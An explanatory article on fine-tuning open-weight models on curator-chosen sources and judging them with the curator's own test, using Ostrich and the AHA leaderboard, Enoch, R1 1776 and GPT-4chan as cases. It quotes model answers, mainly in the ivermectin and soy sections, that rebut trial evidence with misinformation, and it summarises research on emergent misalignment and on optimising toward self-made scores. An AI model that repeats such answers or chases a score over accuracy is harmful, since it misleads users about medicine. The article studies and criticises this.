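# Fine-tuning on chosen sources when the same person also chooses the test of factual accuracy

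## What does it mean to fine-tune on chosen sources, and what would count as an improvement in factual accuracy?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Companies do it to make a model better at answering customers or writing code. Some individuals and small teams do it because they distrust part of what the model learned from the open internet and want to train it further on books, articles and posts that they trust. The curator is the person or small group that picks those sources. After each training run, the curator has to decide whether the new version is more accurate than the old one, and may do so using a test they made themselves.

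This is possible because anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of open-weight models. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers, typically billions of them, that a model uses to predict what comes next in a text. More than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation, according to the count in *Spanner* (2026).

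Many of these are derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning another model or by averaging the weights of several. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also counts compressed copies. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, so the base model, meaning the one a given fine-tune started from, may itself be a fine-tune. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees for 1.86 million models and found that a single IBM model had 146 descendants, including compressed copies, in a tree five generations deep. About a third of the models had no model card, the page on which developers describe what they built, which leaves outsiders with little information about them.

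### Three kinds of training text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. The quantity to push down is the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | tokens before it)

A curator can continue this process on raw text, such as whole books or a run of articles. *Teaching AI compassion through synthetic documents* calls a version of this "document-tuning" and contrasts it with instruction-tuning, which uses questions and model answers. For these pairs, the loss usually counts only the answer's tokens. Somebody has to write the pairs, but a small number can be effective. Meta's *How to fine-tune* (2024) cites a few thousand curated examples that did better than 50,000 machine-generated ones.

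The curator can also supply two answers to each question, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization, compares the model in training with the model as it stood at the start. Write r(y) for the amount by which the log-probability of answer y has risen since then. The loss is

−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how closely the model stays tied to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

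None of these formulas has a term for truth, so learning a false sentence from the training text lowers the loss just as learning a true one does.

### Adapters and merging

Changing every parameter of a large model takes more hardware than most individuals own. Most of the memory is used to store, for each parameter, a gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and running averages of past gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory for fully fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters at 560 gigabytes or more, spread over at least eight data-centre graphics cards.

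A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves each weight matrix W as it was and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Training changes only the thin matrices B and A, while γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000, which is 128 times fewer, and only those need gradients. Training the 70-billion-parameter model now takes 145 gigabytes of memory, including 140 for the frozen weights at two bytes each. Rounding the frozen weights to four bits cuts the total to 44 gigabytes, which fits on one 48-gigabyte card. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) says that doing much the same with a 65-billion-parameter model opened this work to individuals and small labs.

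Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found, in experiments on Llama and Qwen models, that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fall behind once the data exceed what the adapter can hold. A few thousand question-and-answer pairs are well within the safe range, but a whole library may not be. An adapter can change the facts a model gives, such as a date or dosage, because the model computes with W′, the sum of the frozen weights and the adapter's update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore goes too far when it recommends full fine-tuning for a deep change of knowledge on the reasoning that an adapter leaves what the model "knows" in the frozen weights.

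Merging combines the parameters of several models into one model without further training, most simply by averaging them weight by weight. This fails badly between unrelated models, because the hidden units of two separately trained networks are in unrelated orders and the average mixes parts that have different functions. Fine-tunes of a shared base keep the same order and stay close together. According to Song and Zheng (2026) in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the loss of the average of two models θ₁ and θ₂ exceeds the average of their losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve, so merging is safer when the models are closer. Free tools such as MergeKit can merge models, and the small team behind *Ostrich 70B* trained six models in parallel on six graphics cards and merged them into one.

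### One round of the cycle

The curator picks sources, turns them into training text, trains the model on it and saves the result as a checkpoint, a stored version of the model. The curator then asks the checkpoint a list of questions, compares its answers with those of the previous version, and keeps or discards it. If the curator keeps the checkpoint, the next round starts from it. The curator often uses mistakes on the test to choose the next sources, and Meta recommends finding the cases where the model fails and adding examples aimed at them.

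Professionals also use test scores to guide training. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert tells students that benchmark scores determine every training choice in the course, from the mix of data to the checkpoint that ships. The test therefore shapes the model as well as measuring it. Someone must also decide how large a gain is large enough. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate decision from what to measure and how.

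*AHA Leaderboard* (2025), a curator's account of ranking models by how closely they match a few trusted ones, describes an early, manual cycle of training and checking. After each training run, the curator read every question and answer, added curated data, and "could clearly see the improvement".

### Right, wrong and declined

A model's response to a factual question can be correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) defined these grades in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* for SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. Anything else, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against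 Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, naming Wout Weghorst is correct, but naming both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect.

A report of factual accuracy needs the shares of questions the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines. Suppose a curator tests a model on 100 questions, and it gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines 50. The curator then trains it on pairs in which every question receives a confident answer. The new version gets 48 right and 40 wrong, and declines 12. Its share of right answers has risen by eight percentage points, but it gives four times as many wrong answers, and only 55% of the answers it gives are right, down from 80%.

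Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a mistake is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that makes this explicit. For a threshold τ between 0 and 1, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and declining 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above τ. With τ at 0, mistakes carry no penalty and the new version scores higher, 48 to 40. With τ at 0.5, the old version scores higher, 15 to 4. The two tie at about 0.21 because the new version attempted 38 more questions and got 8 more right, or about 21% of the extra answers. The old checkpoint is preferable for anyone who would want better odds than that before hearing an answer.

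Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the older model o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. A benchmark that counts only right answers ranks the older model higher, and it never scores a guess below "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that most popular benchmarks count this way.

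A model can also decline to answer too often. On a multiple-choice test in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy of eight models but declined 63% of the questions that had a valid option. Fine-tuning can raise or lower the refusal rate. Meta warns that a model will probably refuse far too often if 60% of the answers in its training data are refusals when only 5% should be.

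### Accuracy, agreement, tone and values

Every test of this kind measures agreement with an answer key, the list of answers it counts as correct. Whether it also measures accuracy depends on how the key was made. For SimpleQA, one trainer wrote each question and answer with a link to the evidence, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third trainer then answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and from the results Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty. Keys written by experts also contain mistakes. Lambert cites a test that gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth, although it is a synthetic element and probably neither a gas nor noble.

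The *AHA Leaderboard* scores a model by how close its answers come to those of models that the curator selected as "ground truth". A good score indicates accuracy only if the selected models are right, because a model that repeats their errors also scores well.

A curator can make a model blunter or warmer by writing every training example in that tone, without changing the facts. People who evaluate answers by reading them tend to judge tone and accuracy together. In a survey of 51 mostly technical users in *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), 92% said they judge a model's output by its correctness and 59% by its clarity, so a checkpoint whose answers are only better written could be mistaken for a more accurate one.

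Values also differ from facts in that no answer key can settle them. A key can settle how much iron spinach contains, but not whether it is wrong to eat animals. The training documents in *Teaching AI compassion through synthetic documents* are openly meant to teach values. Such training can still change a model's score on a factual test. *ABC Align* (2024) fine-tuned models with an organization's own principles, using only 897 samples, and reported a 23.51% relative increase in Llama3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a public test built around common misconceptions. That gain is known only because a factual test measured it separately. The AHA curator prefers controversial questions with yes-or-no answers and is slowly removing the rest, and a list like that can easily mix disputed facts with values in a single score.

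### Who makes the four choices

Any reported improvement in factual accuracy depends on four choices: the training sources, the test questions, the answer key, and the judge that decides whether an answer matches the key. In a closed evaluation loop, the same person makes the first three choices and in practice usually also picks the judge.

Someone who chooses both the training data and the test may still not fully control the result. The hobbyist who built *Steelman*, a fine-tune for the programming language Ada, chose the training data and wrote the 923 test prompts, but a program passed only if it compiled. The model scored 68.6%, against 40.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from early 2026. The prompts may have suited the fine-tune, and a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, but whether a program compiled did not depend on the hobbyist's judgment. Claims about medicine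 or history can't be checked with a compiler.

| Choice | Closed evaluation loop | Partly open arrangement | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sources | Curator | Curator | Curator |
| Test questions | Curator | Curator | Outsiders |
| Answer key | Curator | Outside standard | Outsiders |
| Judge | Curator, or a model the curator picked | Outside standard | Outsiders |
| Example | *AHA Leaderboard* | *Steelman* | SimpleQA |

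The judges in the AHA case are two language models from Meta and Google, with no evident stake in the result. That helps less than it seems to, because even a fair judge working from the curator's answer key measures how well a model agrees with the curator. The choice of questions also matters, even when the models stay the same. When Itzhak and colleagues rewrote coding questions to suit particular users, the ranking of the two models reversed in several comparisons, while neutral rewrites mostly left it unchanged.

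Small teams end up making all four choices themselves partly because of money. A new test with a trustworthy answer key needs at least two careful people per question, and Lambert reports that a thorough run of a modern suite for AI agents can cost more than $100,000. But cost explains only why a small team does not commission a new test, because existing tests of short factual questions are free to download and quick to run.

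Expertise is harder to get. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, most of whom do not train their own. Fifteen worked with specialists in the subject, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks". A curator working alone on nutrition or history can do the same informal checks and perhaps ask a few friends, but has no specialists to consult.

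People also distrust public benchmarks, for two different reasons. One interviewee found them "bordering on useless", and 86% of the users whom Itzhak and colleagues surveyed had encountered a model that felt markedly different from its scores. They mostly complain that the tests cover the wrong things. The AHA curator objects to the opinions behind the rankings, arguing that popular leaderboards reflect what the general public thinks and that the public is not always right. Running another popular test does not answer that objection. The curator grants that the AHA leaderboard is "somewhat subjective" for now and hopes that other people's models will gradually replace the home-made ones in the key. A newcomer's model can join the key if it scores well on the existing leaderboard and the curator likes it.

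## Which open-weight models have moved toward their curators' views?

Emin Temiz, the curator behind the AHA leaderboard, has been fine-tuning open-weight models since 2024 and releasing them under the name Ostrich. Temiz has published scores, training settings, sample answers and some failures, which makes Ostrich the best-documented example of a closed evaluation loop. Mike Adams, who publishes alternative health news, has made larger claims for the Enoch model and given much less detail. The search company Perplexity and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher also fine-tuned models on text they had chosen, and both have at least one result that did not depend on the maker's own answer key.

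Judging by their published answers, all of these models moved toward their training text. There is much weaker evidence that any of them became more accurate, and some of Ostrich's published answers became less accurate as its score rose.

### The sources behind Ostrich

The first Ostrich was a fine-tune of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Temiz trained it on material about health, nutrition, medicinal herbs, fasting and faith, and on posts from Nostr, a decentralised social network where people often discuss bitcoin and libertarian politics. In the *Ostrich 70B* model card, Temiz describes the data as "mostly what makes sense to me", including some books and some videos, some of which YouTube had banned.

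The collection later grew, and in *Curation is All You Need* (2025) Temiz counts several curators, more than 200 hand-picked people and about 8,000 social media users selected by an algorithm. The article argues that training pulls a model toward the middle of the opinions in its training text, so if most of the text comes from "beneficial people", the result should be close to the truth.

That would follow if those people were usually right and made different mistakes, since those mistakes would tend to cancel. But a curator who picks people whose views make sense to the curator will probably pick people who share some mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those.

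### The AHA test

The test has about 1,000 questions, and because the answers are yes or no, it is easy to check whether two models agree. But as Temiz replaces the uncontroversial questions, the test covers fewer of the ordinary facts on which Ostrich and other models would give the same answer. Each question follows an instruction telling the model that it is "a brave bot and not afraid of telling the truth".

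*AHA Leaderboard* names four "ground truth" models behind its answer key. Satoshi 7B is a bitcoin model that Temiz also found good on health. Temiz included Mike Adams's Neo because Adams trains it on "the correct viewpoints" about health and herbs. The other two are Temiz's own. One was trained only on Nostr posts, and the other is PickaBrain, a project Temiz runs with a few friends. PickaBrain grew out of the first Ostrich, so a new Ostrich can raise its score by resembling an older one.

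The judge models from Meta and Google are Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 27B is also the base model of the Ostrich that Temiz released in May 2025, and PickaBrain used Llama 3, which is closely related to Llama 3.1. It isn't obvious whether these relationships raise or lower the score. The judges mostly decide whether two answers both amount to yes or both to no, which leaves less room for bias than picking the better essay would.

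A match with the key scores +1 and a mismatch −1. In a Hugging Face post, etemiz (2025), as Temiz is known on that site, gave overall scores of 42 for Grok 3, 45 for Llama 4 Maverick and 41 for Qwen 3. The same post turns the scores into a probability that AI brings about doom. Temiz assumed that a score of 50 corresponds to a 10% chance and a score of 20 to a 50% chance, and drew a straight line between them:

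p(doom) = 0.1 + 0.4 × (50 − score)/30

The three models averaged just under 43, which gave about 20%. The two fixed points are guesses, and no evidence in the post connects agreement about herbs or bitcoin with catastrophe. Still, the calculation shows that Temiz treats the score as a measure of how beneficial a model is. Temiz also writes in *AHA Leaderboard* that high-ranking models feel "somewhat closer to truth".

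### How the score chose the checkpoints

Temiz began fine-tuning Gemma 3 in the spring of 2025. Posting as etemiz on Hugging Face, he or she described the goal as a model that would be "based, anti woke, wise, beneficial and then some". Software now selected the datasets and ran the tests, to raise the AHA score as fast as possible.

Temiz described the procedure in an article on Nostr, under the username "someone" (2025). Several graphics cards each trained a copy of Gemma 3 on a different dataset, using low-rank adapters on weights rounded to four bits. About 95% of the training used raw text. Each copy then received a score, and a lottery weighted toward higher-scoring and newer copies selected which ones to train further.

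At the higher learning rates Temiz tried first, about a fifth of the runs overfitted, meaning that the model fitted its training text too closely, and some models began repeating words constantly. Temiz lowered the learning rate and averaged the weights of randomly chosen top scorers, which reduced the damage and made further training possible. To save time, Temiz scored the copies with a faster approximation of the AHA score that used a smaller model.

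Sometimes the scores stopped rising. Temiz then "switched to a different eval", and the copies began to improve again. A second test can be a sensible precaution against overfitting to the first, but it also gives the curator another chance to find a score that rises. The article does not describe the second test, so readers cannot tell which purpose the switch served.

This kind of selection contributes to the shift in the model's answers as well as measuring it. If one copy became more accurate on a medical question and therefore disagreed with Neo and PickaBrain, its score would drop. It would then probably not be chosen in the lottery, and its improvement would be lost. A copy that picked up one of Neo's errors would be more likely to be chosen.

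### From 42 to 55, and then to 71%

The checkpoint that Temiz released on 19 May 2025 scored 55, while unmodified Gemma 3 scored 42. Answers about Nostr hardly improved, which Temiz attributed to short posts and a suspected software bug. Temiz used the same method for both models and published both scores, so the comparison is good evidence that the fine-tune moved toward the answer key, though it doesn't show whether the key was right.

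In *Ostrich 27B*, the model card for a July 2026 release, Temiz reports that the model scored an average of 71% on "AHA 2026". The model is a simple average of two earlier fine-tunes, one of Qwen 3.5 and one of Qwen 3.6.

The figures of 42, 55 and 71 are not comparable because the base models differ and the questions most likely do too, since Temiz keeps replacing them. The 2026 card neither describes the new test nor gives a score for unmodified Qwen, so it doesn't show how much of the 71% came from fine-tuning.

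Even the units may differ. Suppose the 2025 figure is the average of all the +1s and −1s, multiplied by 100. If a share *m* of a model's answers matches the key, then

score = 100 × (2*m* − 1)

A score of 42 would then mean that 71% of the answers matched, and a score of 55 would mean that 77.5% matched. If the 2026 figure is a plain share of matching answers, the new model agreed with its key at the same rate as unmodified Gemma 3 had agreed with the old one. Temiz doesn't define either figure precisely enough to confirm this or rule it out.

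Over about a month in the summer of 2025, a fine-tune of Qwen 3 went from about 0.1 to about 0.5, with some versions reaching 0.6, but Temiz had not yet measured the exact AHA score of any version.

### Seven answers about ivermectin

The Nostr article is unusually useful because it prints answers to the same question from successive versions of the model. One question was whether ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, is effective for healing covid-19.

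| Answer | Does ivermectin work? | What it tells the reader about the evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large trials have not confirmed it | Many large randomised trials found no significant benefit | Discuss it with your doctor |
| 2 | Large trials have not consistently shown it | Larger trials largely failed to find a benefit | Do your own research |
| 3 | Yes, very effective, especially early | Media and medical institutions suppressed or dismissed favourable studies | Try to get it |
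| 4 | Yes, early on, less so later | Institutions deliberately ignored favourable data | Look at the data and decide |
| 5 | Yes, "but it's complicated" | The later, larger studies were flawed | None |
| 6 | Yes, very effective early, and it reduces deaths | Many favourable studies were suppressed or ignored | Ask your doctor about it |
| 7 | Yes, very effective early | Numerous studies before 2022, and a few since, were favourable | None |

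By 2025 several large randomised trials had tested ivermectin on people who were ill at home. In the TOGETHER trial in Brazil, which Reis and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, 1,358 patients received ivermectin or a placebo within a week of their first symptoms. In the ivermectin group, 14.7% went to hospital or needed long observation in an emergency unit, against 16.3% in the placebo group. The relative risk was 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect. The American ACTIV-6 trial tested one dose on about 1,600 people and a higher, longer one on about 1,200 more, and neither sped up recovery.

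Results published in 2024 from the British PRINCIPLE trial were more favorable to ivermectin. People taking the drug reported recovering about two days sooner than people receiving usual care. But the trial had no placebo, so patients knew what they were taking, and ivermectin did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths.

Judged against these trials, the first two answers are right and the other five are wrong. Those five would still be wrong if they were limited to early treatment, because TOGETHER and ACTIV-6 enrolled people in about the first week of illness. There were favourable studies before 2022, but many were small or badly run. One of the most influential was a preprint by Elgazzar and colleagues, which the website hosting it withdrew in July 2021 over concerns about its data.

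A curator who distrusts drug companies might reply, as the fifth answer does, that the large trials were flawed. But the claim that cheap drugs were suppressed is hard to reconcile with the TOGETHER trial, which had earlier reported a benefit from fluvoxamine, an old and cheap antidepressant.

Temiz notes that the model's opinion changed around the third answer, and that such a change moves a question's score from −1 to +1. With the trials as the answer key, the same change turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. This proves that the AHA score can rise when a model gets worse at medicine, though a single question can't show what happened across the other thousand.

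### Eight answers about soy

The model was also asked whether soy is a healthy alternative to meat. Over eight answers, it moved slowly, with some reversals, from a qualified yes to a flat no. The second answer was slightly more favourable than the first. The third was that soy is "generally healthy" but not a perfect substitute, and the fourth was that it is okay in moderation. The fifth was "not really", the sixth went back to okay, and the seventh returned to "not really". The eighth included a warning about "significant risks".

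Temiz explains the backward steps by saying that a language model works with probabilities, but that may be only part of the explanation. *AHA Leaderboard* describes recording answers at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word. If Temiz used that setting here too, the reversals were differences between checkpoints. Such differences are to be expected when the copies learn from different datasets and the curator then merges some of them.

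These answers are harder to mark right or wrong than the ones about ivermectin. Whether something is a "healthy alternative" depends on a person's needs and the rest of their diet, so the third and fourth answers are hardly less accurate than the first. The last answer is different because it makes specific medical claims, including that soy raises the risk of breast cancer. A 2020 study of about 300,000 women in the China Kadoorie Biobank, a long-running health survey, found no significant association between soy intake and breast cancer. Several versions also blamed soy for disturbing men's hormones. A 2021 review by Reed and colleagues pooled 41 clinical studies and found no effect on testosterone or oestrogen in men. One of the reviewers worked for an institute with soy industry funding, so a sceptic could fairly want other evidence as well.

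The tone changed too. Three of the last four answers warn the reader not to fall for "marketing hype", and the later ivermectin answers blame suppression by powerful interests. The model learned both new conclusions and a way to explain why other people disagree. That explanation may make the answers more convincing to a reader who shares the curator's suspicions, even though it adds no evidence about soy or ivermectin.

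Temiz says in *Curation is All You Need* that opinions usually move from certainly A to probably A, then to probably B and finally to certainly B. The soy answers roughly follow that path, but the ivermectin answers don't, because the second still reports the failed trials and the third tells a person with covid-19 to try to get the drug.

### Other changes, intended and unintended

The Nostr article also compares short answers from Gemma 3 before and after fine-tuning. When asked whether a human cell could exist without a designer, the base model said yes, through evolution, while the fine-tune said no, because "complexity implies design". When asked about the first woman, the base model described a human ancestor, while the fine-tune named Eve and attributed this to Islamic tradition. The fine-tune's answer about the cell contradicts evolutionary biology. Its answer about Eve accurately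 reports a religious teaching, although a biologist would understand the question differently.

One change was an improvement by most people's values. When asked whether it would sacrifice human life to advance scientific knowledge, Gemma 3 answered "yes, sometimes", and the fine-tuned model answered no. Facts alone cannot show that "no" is correct, yet Temiz presents this change as the same kind of improvement as those in the medical answers.

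Temiz intended all these changes. As a control, the article includes one provocative question that Temiz had not trained the model on, about misgendering a celebrity to prevent a nuclear war. The model's answer stayed nearly the same. Including a control is a good idea, but one question is too few to show that the model didn't change outside its training topics.

Temiz's July 2026 model card provides better evidence of an unintended change. It says that earlier versions were probably somewhat overfitted. They answered questions well but "failed some of the text processing type of jobs". The AHA test consists entirely of questions and answers, so a model could get worse at working through a long document without its score falling.

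Temiz noticed this because of a plan to add an Ostrich model's "contemplations" on trusted texts to the training data. Unmodified Qwen models could already write these, but Temiz found that a model fine-tuned on the same subjects understood the texts better, which may well be true. With this arrangement, though, a model that has already moved toward the curator's views writes part of the next model's training data, including any misreadings in the curator's favour.

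Temiz gives frequent and fairly frank caveats. On the model card for the first Ostrich, Temiz warns that its answers "will be often unreliable", and on the card for a later *Ostrich 70B* claims only that it is better than Llama 3 "in some areas". In the Nostr article, Temiz double-checks the answers, grants that any single one may be wrong, and argues that the fine-tune should still beat its base on average over many questions. Testing that last claim, which is the important one, would take a large set of questions whose answers came from somewhere other than the ground-truth models.

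Nobody outside the project seems to have published such a test of any Ostrich model. Hosting companies repeat the maker's results. According to Featherless' *Ostrich 27B Qwen3.8 260815* (2026), a version from August 2026 showed better alignment than its base model in "internal evaluations", which are Temiz's.

### Neo and Enoch

Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, runs the websites Natural News and Brighteon. In late 2023 he announced a free, downloadable chatbot about natural medicine, to be built from millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors. David Gorski, a surgeon who has criticised Adams for years, responded in *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (Respectful Insolence, 2023). He argued that a small and heavily biased dataset would produce biased answers, and wondered whether the "AI" would be an old search tool with a new label.

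Gorski was too suspicious on that second point. By March 2025 Temiz was using Adams's Neo models in the AHA answer key, and in July 2025 Adams launched a successor, Enoch. In November, Adams offered a downloadable version on a Telegram channel for Brighteon news. It had 12 billion parameters and could run on a phone. Adams said it took about $2 million and two years of work, and was trained on more than 10,000 books and hundreds of millions of pages.

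Gorski's main prediction, about the model's answers, has held up better, at least in the examples Adams chose to publish. One answer in a Brighteon post calls climate science a "junk science hoax" and gives global depopulation as the hoax's ultimate goal. Adams presents such answers as proof that the model tells the truth. They show that Enoch can produce its curator's views, but a handful of published examples can't show how often it does so or how it responds to a question that doesn't invite those views.

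When Enoch launched, Adams wrote on Brighteon's channel that it had beaten ChatGPT in "reality-based scoring", and that this had not been hard because the CIA controls ChatGPT. Later posts claim that it also outperforms Grok and Gemini on nutrition, disease and the toxicity of vaccines. The announcements don't include the questions, an answer key, or a score for the model that Adams started from, whereas Temiz published scores from before and after fine-tuning.

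There also seems to be no independent measurement of Neo or Enoch. Gorski wrote before there was a model to test, so the criticism is based on the training data, not on test results. The AHA leaderboard isn't an independent measurement either, because it treats Neo as a source of correct answers. Ostrich and Neo were built by curators with similar views, so the two models would be likely to agree about a herb whether or not it works.

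The channel that promotes Enoch also advertises supplements from Adams's Health Ranger Store, so Adams, who judges the model, can profit from what it recommends. That doesn't make its answers about nutrition false, but it is another reason to want an outside check.

### R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1. R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reasoned well for an open-weight model, but it avoided questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. Perplexity wanted to remove this behaviour and keep the model's reasoning ability.

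Perplexity asked human experts to list about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, then collected 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained the model on factual answers to them. It tested the model on more than 1,000 other examples on sensitive subjects, and human annotators and judge models checked whether each answer was evasive or sanitised. The company reported that the censorship had nearly disappeared and that scores on public mathematics and reasoning tests were about the same as before.

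Perplexity picked the training topics, the test questions and the judges of censorship, so the censorship half of its evaluation resembles a closed evaluation loop. The reasoning tests were an outside check, because other people had written them and their answers had nothing to do with China. They checked for the kind of unintended damage that Temiz discovered late, and a drop in the scores would have been visible.

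In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), outside researchers Rager, Wendler and colleagues built a program that repeatedly prompts a model to reveal the subjects it refuses to discuss. They used it to test whether a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 had lost its censorship as intended. The censorship was gone at full precision, but some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back when they compressed the model by rounding its weights.

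That result supports Perplexity's claim but also limits it. Many individuals run compressed copies because the full model does not fit on their hardware, and these copies may behave differently from the version its maker tested. Neither evaluation measured factual accuracy as such, and a model that no longer avoids a question about Taiwan can still get the date of an election wrong.

### GPT-4chan

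GPT-4chan is older and much cruder. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. He then let the model post thousands of messages on the forum. Hugging Face blocked downloads of it soon after its release.

GPT-4chan imitated the forum successfully, and its posts were predictably offensive. More surprisingly, Kilcher reported in the model card that it did significantly better than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions.

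Kilcher ran the test, but other researchers wrote its questions and answer key, and the result could easily have gone the other way. In those respects, it is better evidence than anything Temiz or Adams has published. Still, it would be strange to conclude that training on three years of anonymous political abuse made the model a more reliable source of facts.

The design of TruthfulQA suggests a less surprising explanation. Many of its 817 questions were chosen because models of the time tended to answer them with popular errors, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that has learned to contradict what most people say can do better on such questions without learning any medicine. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-4chan, but it could happen with any fine-tune on contrarian sources, including Ostrich, so a curator should not rely on TruthfulQA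 alone.

### Shifts beyond the trained topic

Temiz expects training on good material to improve a model outside the subjects that material covers, and calls this "emergent alignment". The best evidence that the effects of training can spread in this way comes from experiments in which training made models worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

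A follow-up, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is closer to what curators do. Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned small open-weight models on bad medical advice. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even with a very small adapter. But the researchers made the advice harmful on purpose, while a curator's books mix true and false claims that their authors mostly believe. It is unclear how much of the effect such books would produce.

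Harmless training material can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, to give birds their nineteenth-century names. On subjects other than birds, the model began answering as if it were still the nineteenth century, and it cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. A curator who trains a model on old herbals to teach it the remedies might also teach it some of the period's other beliefs.

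None of these experiments tested Ostrich or Enoch. The July 2026 Ostrich card hints at a wider shift, in a long passage the model generated about how AI companies choose their training data. The passage includes a complaint that other models give a "sanitized version" of the moon landing, a subject that isn't on the card's list of training areas. Temiz printed the passage as a point in the model's favour, so the shift may not count as unintended.

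Such shifts can also pass from one model to another. Featherless reports that for the August 2026 version, Temiz extracted the changes that fine-tuning had made to Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 and applied them to Qwen 3.8. The newer base model thus took on part of the curator's earlier work, along with any errors it contained.

How often this happens across the millions of derivatives on Hugging Face is unknown. Laufer and colleagues' family trees cannot show it, because they are based on model cards and other descriptive data. Measuring drift in factual accuracy would require asking a base model and several generations of its descendants the same questions, then marking the answers against a key that none of the models' makers had chosen.

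## Why can the curator's score rise whether or not the model becomes more accurate?

A curator who trains a model on chosen sources and then grades it with an answer key that reflects their views will usually see the score rise. How strongly that rise suggests the model became more accurate depends on how often the score would have risen without any gain in accuracy.

### How much a rising score can prove

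Suppose someone thinks a new checkpoint is as likely as not to be more accurate than the last one. Then its score rises. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(rise if more accurate) / P(rise if not more accurate)

In a closed evaluation loop, the score is likely to rise whether or not the model improved. The training text agrees with the answer key, and the curator may have kept this checkpoint because it scored well. If a rise is 95% likely when the model improved and 90% likely when it didn't, seeing one moves even odds of improvement to about 1.06 to 1, a probability of 51%. The rise is therefore very weak evidence that the model improved.

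Now suppose an improved model passes a stricter check 80% of the time and an unimproved one passes it 20% of the time. A pass then moves the odds of improvement from even to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. These figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends only on their ratio. An improved model is less likely to pass this check than to score higher on the curator's test, but a pass is better evidence of improvement because an unimproved model would probably have failed.

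Repeating the test adds little evidence that the model has become more accurate, because every round uses similar sources and much the same answer key. If the key is wrong about a herb, that error can raise the score in every round. Even if each rise were independent evidence, ten in a row would bring the probability to 63%, and it would take 26 to match a single pass on the stricter check.

A score that fails to rise is more informative than one that rises. With the same figures, this is twice as likely when the model hasn't improved (10% against 5%), so it should lower the probability that the model has improved from 50% to 33%. Temiz switched tests when Ostrich's scores stalled. A curator who always does this loses that useful warning and will eventually find a test that shows a rise. The probability of a rise then approaches 100% whether or not the model has improved, so a rise is no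 longer evidence of improvement.

### A gauge checked against itself

Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works, but believes whatever it shows. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she has a perfect track record for the gauge and infers that it is reliable.

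She has never checked the tank with a dipstick. A broken gauge would have the same perfect record, so the probability of that record is 100% whether or not the gauge works, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.

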